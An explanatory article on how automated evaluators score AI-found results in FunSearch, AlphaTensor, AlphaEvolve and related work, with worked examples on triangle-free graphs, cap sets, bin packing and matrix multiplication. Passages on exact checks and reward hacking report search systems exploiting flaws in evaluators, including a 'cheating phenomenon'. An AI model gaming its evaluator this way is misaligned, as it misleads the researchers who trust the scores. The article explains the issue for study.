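# Scientific discoveries scored by automated evaluators, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

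## What does it mean to score a discovery by running code?

An automated evaluator is a computer program that scores a proposed scientific result without human judgment. This works well for some results, such as a set of points with no three on a line, which a program can check, or a sorting routine, which it can time. Since 2022, AI systems have searched for new results of this kind by generating many proposals, scoring each one and building on the best. They have found mathematical objects larger than any that people had constructed, and routines that now run in widely used software.

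A *candidate* is anything the search proposes for scoring, such as a graph, an algorithm, or a program that produces either. An *evaluator* takes a candidate and returns one or more numerical scores. The *search loop* uses the better-scoring candidates to propose new ones, which the evaluator then scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluator as a mathematical function from solutions to numbers, which the search tries to maximize. For a mathematical problem, this function is usually very simple. If the aim is a large graph with some property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. People still write the evaluator, so they decide what counts as better.

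### A graph with six edges

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them. One problem is to find the most edges a graph can have without containing a triangle, which is three vertices with an edge between every two. *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) introduces its search method with this problem on 20 vertices. With five vertices, the problem is small enough to work through by hand.

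Suppose a graph has five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, and an edge from each of 2 and 4 to each of 1, 3 and 5, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 edges. An evaluator checks all 10 sets of three vertices, finds that each is missing at least one edge, and returns 6. This proves that a graph with five vertices can have 6 edges without containing a triangle, whether the graph came from a mathematician, a language model or coin tosses. An explicit object like this is called a *construction*, and exhibiting one proves that something at least this good exists.

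This doesn't show whether 7 is possible, because the evaluator scored only one graph and the question is about all of them. With 5 vertices, a computer can answer it by brute force. There are 10 possible edges, each present or absent, so it has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs to score. With 20 vertices there are 190 possible edges and about 10⁵⁷ graphs, which is too many for any computer to score.

A theorem that the Dutch mathematician Willem Mantel stated in 1907 settles the larger sizes: a triangle-free graph on n vertices has at most n²/4 edges. The proof is short, but scoring single graphs would not have produced it. Let the graph have m edges, and write d(v) for the number of edges at vertex v. If an edge joins x and y, no third vertex can be a neighbour of both, so d(x) + d(y) ≤ n. Add up this inequality over all m edges. On the left, each vertex v contributes d(v) once for every edge it has,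 so the squares d(v)² sum to at most nm. The numbers d(v) sum to 2m, and n numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, which here gives 4m²/n. So 4m²/n ≤ nm, and therefore m ≤ n²/4. For n = 5 the limit is 6.25, so 7 edges are impossible.

A *bound* is a proven limit on an unknown best value. The six-edge graph gives a lower bound of 6 and Mantel's theorem gives an upper bound of 6, so the five-vertex problem is solved. In open problems the two bounds usually differ, and a construction can improve only one of them.

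In some problems, a search can improve the upper bound rather than the lower one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) considers the largest constant for which an inequality holds for every non-negative function. Any single function for which the inequality is nearly tight gives an upper bound on that constant. Before this work, mathematicians knew that the constant lay between 1.28 and 1.50992. A search for better functions can lower the upper bound, but raising the lower bound takes a proof about all functions.

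### Why checking can cost less than finding

An evaluator can check all 1,140 triples of vertices in a 20-vertex graph in a small fraction of a second. Finding the best graph is harder, even for a problem this simple. Charton and colleagues started from an empty graph and added random edges as long as no triangle appeared. They did this 40,000 times. The results clustered around 66 edges, and the best two runs reached 99, just below the true maximum of 100.

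A search that only adds edges can get stuck even with five vertices. If the vertices form a ring, with an edge between neighbours, the graph has 5 edges and no triangle. Any further edge would create a triangle, so the search stops there. To reach 6 edges, it would have to remove one, which makes the score worse, and then add two. A candidate that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere, is a *local optimum*, and large problems have many of them.

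The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), describes such problems as "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". Wang, Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generator-verifier gap in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which builds a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems around it. The gap is especially wide for matrix multiplication. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues explain in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022) that a multiplication scheme amounts to a way of writing one fixed three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple pieces. Finding a sum with few pieces is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking a proposed sum takes only elementary arithmetic: add the pieces and compare the result with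 the table.

Nobody has proved that gaps like this are unavoidable. The open question, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. According to Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*, the right kind of yes would break most online security systems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) notes announced solutions to two other problems on its million-dollar list, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but none to P versus NP. So when people call a problem easy to check and hard to solve, they usually mean it is hard with the methods known so far.

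Not every task is easier to check than to solve. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts sudoku, where checking a finished grid is trivial, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it. Some solutions take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but learning whether it benefits people would take years. Novikov and colleagues therefore leave tasks that need manual experiments outside the scope of their system.

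### What a high score establishes

An *exact check* is an evaluator whose pass proves the claimed property, such as a program verifying that no three listed points lie on a line. The proof holds only if the program tests the property itself and not something close to it. For example, a computer can't test a function at infinitely many points, so an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere may test a fine grid of points instead, and the function can dip below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw their system exploit approximations of this kind. Rounding can cause similar errors, which Fawzi and colleagues avoided by allowing only a few fixed coefficients in their schemes, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

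Some problems in Wang and colleagues' benchmark require an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal. The evaluator accepts a formula that matches the decimal to as many as 20 digits, but Wang and colleagues treat it as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. The benchmark also includes constructions, which it checks exactly.

A *measured score* comes from running the candidate on real hardware or data, such as by timing a sorting routine on a particular processor. A good time shows that the routine was fast on that machine with those inputs. Routines may rank differently on another chip, and repeated timings vary even on one machine. To handle this noise, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, timed their routines on 100 machines and reported the fifth percentile with a confidence interval.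 This makes the score more reliable, but it still describes performance only on those machines.

A *proxy score* comes from a simulation or model that stands in for the quantity people care about, such as a computed estimate of a crystal's stability. A high score shows only that the candidate does well in the model. Any further conclusion depends on how accurate the model is for candidates of that kind. Searching makes errors more of a problem, because even a model that errs at random will overrate some candidates, and a search that keeps the top scorers collects them. A crude proxy can still work well within limits. Mankowitz and colleagues could use the number of instructions in a sorting routine as a proxy for its running time when the routine had no branches. In routines with branches, fewer instructions did not always mean less time, so they measured running time instead.

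A candidate can receive more than one kind of score. For example, an evaluator can check exactly whether a matrix multiplication scheme is correct, then measure its speed on a given chip. The speed result is much less likely than the correctness result to hold on other chips.

### How the search uses the score

A search needs to know which failures are near misses. Charton and colleagues point out that no single score function belongs to the triangle problem. One option is to give minus infinity to any graph with a triangle and the number of edges to the rest. Another is

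score = edges − 2 × triangles.

Adding an edge between vertices 1 and 3 of the six-edge graph above gives it 7 edges and 2 triangles, for a score of 3. The strict version would have rejected this graph, along with graphs that are nothing but triangles. The lenient version is also safe because deleting an edge from a triangle loses one point and gains at least two, so the highest-scoring graphs never contain triangles. They report that the lenient version often does slightly better. Omar Fawzi (2026), one of FunSearch's creators, likewise lists fast evaluation "with signal of performance" in the slides *FunSearch* among the features that made their problems suitable.

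*Evolutionary search* is one way to use such scores. The program keeps a population of candidates, drops the low-scoring ones and makes altered copies of the high-scoring ones for the next round. Keeping many different candidates makes the search less likely to get stuck on one pentagon. Charton and colleagues used a related method. They trained a small neural network on the best quarter of their 40,000 graphs, had it generate similar ones, and repaired and extended those with the same simple procedure as before. Out of 37,000 new starting graphs, 46 reached the maximum of 100 edges, which none of the original 40,000 had done.

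The candidates can also be programs that draw graphs. Random changes to a program's characters nearly always break it, but a language model trained on code can write variants that run and make some sense. Suppose the current program joins two vertices when their numbers add up to a multiple of 3. On five vertices, it produces 4 edges and no triangle. A model might change the rule to "when the sum is even", which joins 1, 3 and 5 in a triangle, so the evaluator rejects it. Another variant, "when the sum is odd", gives the six-edge graph. An *evolutionary coding agent* repeats this process at scale, using a language model to rewrite programs, an evaluator to score them, and the better programs to seed the next round.

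Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph, so this kind of search tests far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that it can still be worthwhile because many of the objects mathematicians look for have short descriptions in code. The countless messy local optima may have no such descriptions, so searching among programs tends to avoid them.

Unlike a single object, a program may fail on cases the search never tried. A *held-out test* checks the program on such cases. The multiple-of-3 rule passes on five vertices, but on nine it joins 3, 6 and 9 in a triangle. The odd-sum rule passes at every size, because any three whole numbers include two that are both even or both odd, and those two have an even sum. Wei observes that for a single unsolved problem the distinction between training and test cases disappears, because that problem is the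 only case anyone wants solved. A held-out test is needed for a rule that will schedule next month's computing jobs, but not for a record-breaking graph.

The last term is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of making the intended progress. Suppose the triangle evaluator subtracted only a quarter of a point per triangle. The graph with all 10 possible edges on five vertices contains 10 triangles, so it would score 7.5 and beat the 6 scored by the best triangle-free graph. The loop could not detect the mistake because it has no information about what the evaluator's author intended. Georgiev and colleagues saw enough of this behaviour to name it a "cheating phenomenon".

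Four Google DeepMind systems produced most of the early results. AlphaTensor (2022) found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev (2023) found shorter and faster sorting routines. FunSearch (2023) paired a language model with an evaluator and found larger cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended FunSearch's method from single short functions to whole files of code.

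## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets?

A *cap set* is a set of points with no three on a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to 0, which means the values are either all the same or all different. In the card game SET, each card is a point in the four-dimensional version of this space, with four attributes that each have three possible values, and a "SET" is a line.

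In two dimensions there are nine points, from 00 to 22. The set 00, 01, 10, 11 is a cap set, because a line must take all three values in at least one coordinate and none of these points contains a 2. The same argument gives a cap set of 2ⁿ points in n dimensions.

A cap set in the plane cannot have five points. The plane splits into three parallel rows, and no row can hold more than two of the points, so the five would have to split 2, 2 and 1. Three other lines pass through the point that is alone in its row, and together they cover the other two rows. Those rows hold four points of the set, so one of the three lines contains two of them, which form a line of three with the lone point.

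The largest cap sets in dimensions 2 to 6 have 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points, according to *Maximum numbers of cards that would have no SET* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Nobody knows the maximum in any higher dimension. Eight dimensions have 6,561 points and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets, but an evaluator can check one set quickly. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so the evaluator can go through the pairs and look up whether the third point is in the set, which takes 130,816 lookups for 512 points.

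### The skeleton and the loop

FunSearch asks a language model to write only one function of a program. People write the rest, a fixed *skeleton*. For cap sets, the model writes a *priority function*, which takes a point and returns a number. The skeleton sorts all the points by priority, starts with an empty set, and adds each point in turn unless it would complete a line. The score is the size of the final set.

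If the function gives every point the same priority and the skeleton breaks ties in counting order, the skeleton accepts exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2, which gives 8 points in three dimensions and 256 in eight. A better function for three dimensions returns 1 for a point (a, b, c) if c = a² + b² modulo 3, and 0 otherwise. Nine points get priority 1, and no three of them lie on a line, so the skeleton accepts all nine, the maximum in three dimensions. Even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, so the search can compare any two functions that run.

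The search starts from a trivial function that returns a constant. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, each step then works as follows:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scorers, and labels them version 0 and version 1 in order of score.
2. It puts both in a prompt, followed by the first line of an empty version 2.
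3. The language model, a Google model for code called Codey, fills in version 2. Its training is finished, so it learns nothing from the search except what the prompt contains.
4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. If the program crashes or takes too long, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise it stores the function with its score.

To keep the functions varied, FunSearch divides them into *islands* that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest, and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island. This ends searches that are stuck and gives more time to promising ones. Within an island, it groups functions that have the same scores on all test inputs and favours the shorter functions in each group.

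A typical run used 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators. One of the harder results took about two million programs, and the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that such an experiment costs $800 to $1,400 on rented computers.

FunSearch can handle large objects because it searches for programs that generate them. For example, a few lines of code generate one of its results, a list of 237,984 strings. Alhussein Fawzi, the paper's corresponding author, told the computer scientist Ernest Davis that the team had first tried reinforcement learning on the constructions themselves, but it didn't scale to large problems. The team attributes FunSearch's better scaling to its preference for short programs. In his review of the work, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), Davis objects that this explanation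 is incomplete. A program that finds the largest cap set by trying every possibility is also short, at about 40 lines, but it would never finish. The useful programs are both short and fast, and the evaluator's time limit rules out slow ones.

### Larger cap sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the largest that people had constructed had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size. The team simplified by hand the program that produced it into an explicit description of the set, which resembles the known 112-point set in six dimensions.

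Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension. If you join the coordinates of every point in one cap set to those of every point in another, you get a cap set whose size is the product of their sizes and whose dimension is the sum of their dimensions. A cap set of size s in n dimensions therefore guarantees growth by a factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension. This factor is 2 for the four-point set in the plane and 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 for the 112-point set. The new 512-point set gives only 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, which is a weaker bound than the 112-point set gives. The better bound came from a different finite object, an *admissible set*.

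An admissible set is a list of recipes for combining small cap sets more efficiently than multiplication does. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, use a simple kind that works even with the nine points of the plane. Reading 2 as −1 puts the point 00 in the centre. Around it are four corners, which have no zero coordinate, and four sides, which have exactly one. The centre, the corners and the sides are each a cap set. Write 0 for the centre, 1 for the corners and 2 for the sides, and take five recipes:

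02222, 10222, 11022, 11102, 11110

Each recipe describes points in ten dimensions, with one symbol for each pair of coordinates. The first recipe has the centre in the first pair and any of the four sides in each of the other four pairs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 points. The five recipes together give 1,280 points, compared with 1,024 from multiplying five copies of the four-point set.

To see that no three of the 1,280 points lie on a line, consider which recipes they come from:

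- **All from one recipe.** They can't lie on a line, because a recipe just multiplies cap sets.
- **Two from one recipe and one from another.** Look at the pair of coordinates where the shared recipe has its 0. Two points have the centre there and the third doesn't, so the sum isn't zero.
- **All from different recipes.** In some pair of coordinates, one point has the centre, one a corner and one a side. These add up to zero only if the side is the negative of the corner, but the negative of a corner is another corner.

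Multiplying copies of the 1,280-point set gives a growth factor of 1280^(1/10) ≈ 2.045 instead of 2, so a list of five strings improves the bound for every sufficiently high dimension.

In general, the strings of an admissible set all have the same number of nonzero symbols, and no two have them in the same positions. Any three strings must have a position where their symbols are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. A program can check these conditions exactly, and the score is the number of strings. The record bounds use larger starting cap sets and far longer lists.

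FunSearch first found a full-size admissible set of strings with 12 positions, 7 of them nonzero, which raised the lower bound on the growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. A full-size set has a string for every possible choice of the 7 nonzero positions, 792 in all. When the team read the program, they noticed that it treated the positions as four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any group left the set unchanged. Three of the five runs succeeded, and all three found a set with this symmetry, even though fewer than 1% of full-size sets with these parameters have it.

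The team then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which left far fewer choices, so it could find larger sets. One of these, a set of 237,984 strings with 24 positions each, raised the bound to 2.2202. According to the team, this was the largest improvement in 20 years.

*X-evolve* (2025), another search with language models, later found a set of 1,270,863 strings that gives a lower bound of 2.2203. A higher bound was already known, as *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) credits the mathematician Eric Naslund with 2.2208. Lu (2026) proved the current record, 2.2292, in November 2026 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. The proof uses FunSearch's 512-point set. Lu deletes one of the set's eight coordinates, which makes 320 of the points coincide in pairs, and builds new seven-dimensional pieces from the resulting 160 points. The best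 upper bound is 2.7551, which searching for constructions cannot lower. It comes from a 2017 proof by Dion Gijswijt and Jordan Ellenberg, who later worked on FunSearch.

*Admissable sets do not exist for all parameters* (2024) proves that only finitely many full-size admissible sets exist outside a few known families, which also limits the search for ever larger ones. Partial sets, like the one with 237,984 strings, remain possible. Hametner and Tyrrell also prove that for every cap set, some cap set in a higher dimension has a better growth factor, so multiplying a single cap set by itself can never reach the best possible factor. Their method would improve 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

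### Packing bins

The team also used FunSearch on *online bin packing*, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go straight into bins of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are *first fit*, which uses the first bin with enough room, and *best fit*, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority.

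One training set had 20 lists of 120 items, with item sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. Another had five lists of 5,000 items and a bin capacity of 100, with item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that fits many real scheduling workloads. The team tested the functions on new lists from the same distributions. OR1 to OR4 are standard benchmark sets with evenly spread sizes and increasing numbers of items. The table gives the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on what any packing needs, even with all the items known in advance.

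| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why FunSearch's function for evenly spread sizes does well. The function accepts a bin if the item would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise it looks for a bin that would have more than 21 units left. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two bins have 72 and 95 units left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 12, which no later item can fill because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's function puts it in the second and leaves 35 units, enough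 for a later item. This helps only if enough items follow, and with fewer than 90 items best fit does better.

These held-out tests cover only new and longer lists of the same kinds of items. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested other kinds, comparing five heuristics from language-model searches, three of them from FunSearch, with five designed by people on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, and the FunSearch function for evenly spread sizes came second. The function for Weibull sizes came last on every dataset, including one with Weibull sizes but different parameters. Its overall figure for excess bins was almost 20 times that of best fit. Adjusting the constants in the functions made little difference.

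Sim and colleagues also reproduced the original gains. On Weibull lists of 5,000 items like those in training, they measured an excess of 0.69% for FunSearch and 4.14% for best fit. So FunSearch found rules that beat the standard ones on the distributions it trained on, and the advantage carries over to longer lists, but it didn't find a better general rule for packing bins. A specialised rule can still be useful if the workload stays much the same, as in the data-centre scheduling that Google later gave to AlphaEvolve.

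Herrmann and Pallez doubt that even the specialised rules count as discoveries. They found no earlier work on these distributions, so best fit was easy to beat. They also wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a roomy fit. It slightly beat FunSearch's functions on both training distributions, and tuning it took minutes on a laptop. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

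They also dispute the claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. One line of the Weibull function subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. They could explain the function only by running experiments, as they would have with a program they couldn't read. The symmetry in the admissible sets is better evidence for the claim, because the team discovered it from the code and used it to get a better result.

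### What did people contribute?

Davis argues that people did most of the mathematical work. They chose the problem, wrote the skeleton and the evaluator, and didn't tell the model in the prompt what the functions were for. Without that information, Davis argues, even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no chance to use its abilities. Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for recognising the symmetry and using it, and calls FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics.

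The team's tests support the point about the skeleton. With the skeleton, FunSearch found the full-size symmetric set with 15 positions in two of five runs. When the model had to write code that ordered all the candidate strings itself, no run succeeded. The model did speed up the search. In the best run on this problem, the search started 1,161 strings short of the maximum and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. Davis notes that a version with random changes to the code needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 strings of the maximum.

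In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) built a version of FunSearch that mathematicians can use without expertise in machine learning. They tested it with seven language models on cap sets and two other problems, at $0.50 to $20 per run. It improved on its starting functions in all three but set no records. In eight dimensions, the best runs reached 448 points, the same size as the product of the 112-point and four-point sets. Expensive models did no better overall than cheap ones, which fits Davis's view that the search makes little use of a model's mathematical knowledge. Eight short runs costing $4 in total beat one long run costing $25.

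Davis had been surprised that the skeleton was so simple, and suggested functions that take account of the points already chosen. Ellenberg and colleagues tried this on another problem, placing as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. These functions did worse than fixed priorities. Starting from a full grid and removing points did worse still, and the evolved functions were less effective than removing points at random. Building mirror symmetry into the skeleton helped, raising the best result on a 64 × 64 grid from 86 points to 96 for the same effort, still short of the record of 110. The choice of skeleton matters, and even experts had to find a good one by trial and error.

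In the grid problem, the evolved functions nearly always gave higher priority to points near the edge, and a function trained on a 9 × 9 grid still beat random priorities on much larger grids. Ellenberg and colleagues then saw that this was likely because points near the edge tend to be further apart, and distances between far-apart points are less likely to be equal. They call this "obvious once observed", but say it hadn't occurred to them until they saw what the programs produced.

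## What did AlphaTensor count, and what does the count leave out?

A year before FunSearch, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers than the standard method. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, simulations and neural network training. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For two 2×2 matrices A and B, the top left entry of the product is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The product has four entries, and each requires two multiplications, so the standard method takes 8.

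### Seven products instead of eight

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a scheme with 7 products. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write it like this:

- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
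- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The four entries of the result are then

- c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆
- c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂
- c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆
- c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

For c₁₂, the product p₁ contributes a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ and p₂ contributes a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The scheme uses one fewer multiplication but 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4.

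When the entries are single numbers, saving one multiplication doesn't justify the extra additions. The scheme is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, you can cut each into four 2×2 blocks and treat the blocks as entries. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but the scheme still works because every product keeps entries from the first matrix on the left and entries from the second on the right. It takes 7 products of blocks, each of which takes 7 multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the standard 64.

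Doubling the matrix size multiplies the number of products by 7 instead of 8, so multiplying two n×n matrices takes about n^2.807 products instead of n³ (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807). A scheme that multiplies k×k matrices with R products gives an exponent of logₖ R. The additions matter less as the blocks grow, because adding two m×m blocks takes m² operations, while multiplying them by the standard method takes about 2m³.

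### A scheme as a sum of simple tables

A *tensor* here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. The tensor for multiplying two 2×2 matrices has one position for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry from the result, so it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions. A position holds a 1 if the product of the two matrix entries is one of the terms added to get that entry of the result, and a 0 otherwise. There are eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the standard method.

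Each product in a scheme also gives a table. For example, p₂ multiplies a₁₁ + a₁₂ by b₂₂ and enters c₁₁ with a minus sign and c₁₂ with a plus sign. Its table has −1 at (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₁), and +1 at (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₂, b₂₂, c₁₂). Only the last of these four entries belongs in the target, and the tables of other products cancel the rest. A table built by multiplying three lists of coefficients is a *rank-one tensor*. A scheme is correct exactly when its rank-one tensors add up to the target.

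The *tensor rank* is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that can do this. It is 7 for 2×2 matrices and unknown for 3×3 matrices. The best known schemes for 3×3 matrices use 23 products, the same number as a scheme Julian Laderman published in 1976. Papers in this field often call the number of products in a scheme its "rank", but the true tensor rank may be lower, as *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂* (2026) points out.

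### The game

AlphaTensor searches for schemes by playing a single-player game that Fawzi and colleagues call TensorGame. The game starts with the target table. In each move, the player chooses three lists of coefficients, and the program subtracts the rank-one tensor they define from the table. The player wins by reaching a table of zeros. The player loses one point per move, so the standard method for 2×2 matrices scores −8 and Strassen's scheme scores −7.

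A player who runs out of moves loses extra points, equal to an upper limit on how many more moves the remaining table could need. This penalty distinguishes near misses from worse failures in the search, and ensures that a player never gains by using up the moves on purpose.

If subtracting the pieces leaves a table of zeros, the pieces add up to the target, which proves that the scheme works for all matrices. For 4×4 matrices, the check compares 4,096 numbers.

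Winning in few moves is hard because the player usually has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step, compared with a few hundred in Go. AlphaTensor builds on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how many more are needed to win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

Tables are hard to solve but easy to build from a known solution, so the team generated 5 million random tables this way and trained the network both to recover their solutions and on its own games. The combination did much better than either kind of training alone, even though random tables don't look much like the real targets. AlphaTensor also played in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. Changing coordinates changes the table but not its rank, and a solution in any system can be translated back to the original. Training took about a week, with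 1,600 programs playing games in parallel.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. The team combined AlphaTensor's schemes to reduce the number for more than 70 larger matrix sizes. AlphaTensor also found over 14,000 essentially different schemes that multiply 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications. The only one known before was Strassen's scheme applied twice.

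A skew-symmetric matrix changes sign when you swap its rows and columns. AlphaTensor found schemes for multiplying such a matrix by a vector at sizes 3 to 6, and the team noticed a pattern in them. They proved that the pattern works at every size n and takes about n²/2 multiplications, where earlier methods took about n².

### 47 products, but only modulo 2

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 products. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, which has just the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Because even numbers count as 0 there, a scheme is correct even if the coefficients in its result are off by even numbers. Such a scheme can fail in ordinary arithmetic, although any ordinary scheme with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found no 4×4 scheme with fewer than 49 products.

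*Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary of the work for a general audience, describes the 47-product scheme as one for matrices "that contain binary numbers". This is easy to misread because the arithmetic must also be modulo 2. If both matrices contain only 1s, every entry of their ordinary product is 4, but the scheme returns 0.

AlphaTensor avoids rounding errors by allowing only a short list of coefficients. The team lists this restriction as a weakness, since the search could miss good schemes that need other coefficients. The 48-product schemes that people and AlphaEvolve later found for 4×4 matrices use fractions.

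### The fastest scheme on one device

The number of products is a poor guide to running time, so Fawzi and colleagues also trained AlphaTensor to find fast schemes for particular hardware. Whenever AlphaTensor found a scheme that passed the exact check for correctness, the program timed the scheme on the target device and subtracted a multiple of the measured running time from the score.

For the test, the team multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and on a Google TPU v2, a chip for machine learning. They cut each matrix into 16 blocks of 2,048 × 2,048. AlphaTensor's algorithm determined how to combine the blocks, and each device's usual routine multiplied them.

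According to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, the schemes were 8.5% faster than the usual implementation on the GPU and 10.3% faster on the TPU. Google DeepMind reports 10–20%, probably because the team also timed larger matrices. Only part of this gain is due to AlphaTensor, since applying Strassen's scheme twice also beat the usual implementation.

The new schemes used the same number of products as Strassen's scheme applied twice, but more additions. They were faster because the compiler, which translates the scheme into instructions for the device, could merge many of the additions into single steps. A search that rewarded only fewer operations would not have ranked them above Strassen's.

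The team then timed both schemes on both devices. Each did better on the device it was made for, but the gains carried over to larger matrices on the same device.

### Additions, memory and rounding errors

Dumas and colleagues give a formula for the total number of operations in a 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices. It implies 315 additions and multiplications by constants on top of the 48 products. Here is how that compares with the other methods when the entries are single numbers:

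| Method for 4×4 matrices | Products | Other operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Strassen's scheme applied twice | 49 | 198 | 247 |
| 48-product scheme | 48 | 315 | 363 |

The 48-product scheme takes fewer operations than Strassen's only when the blocks have more than about 59 rows. For m×m blocks, it avoids one block product, which takes about 2m³ operations, but adds 117 block operations of m² each.

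In practice the blocks may have to be larger than that, because operations don't all take the same time. A processor uses each number it fetches from memory only once when it adds two blocks, but many times when it multiplies them. Additions therefore spend more of their time waiting for memory, and a count of operations doesn't include that wait.

People have also tried to reduce the number of additions in 3×3 schemes while keeping 23 products. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a series of papers that brought it down from 60 to 52. None of these reductions would count as progress if the score were the number of products.

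Schemes with the same number of products can also differ in accuracy. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1.23 and b₂₂ = 1000. The correct value of c₁₂ is 1.23, which the standard method gives. In Strassen's scheme, p₁ = 1.23 − 1000 = −998.77, which rounds to −999, and p₂ = 1000, so their sum is 1 instead of 1.23. Real computers keep more digits, but the same kind of error builds up over many levels of recursion.

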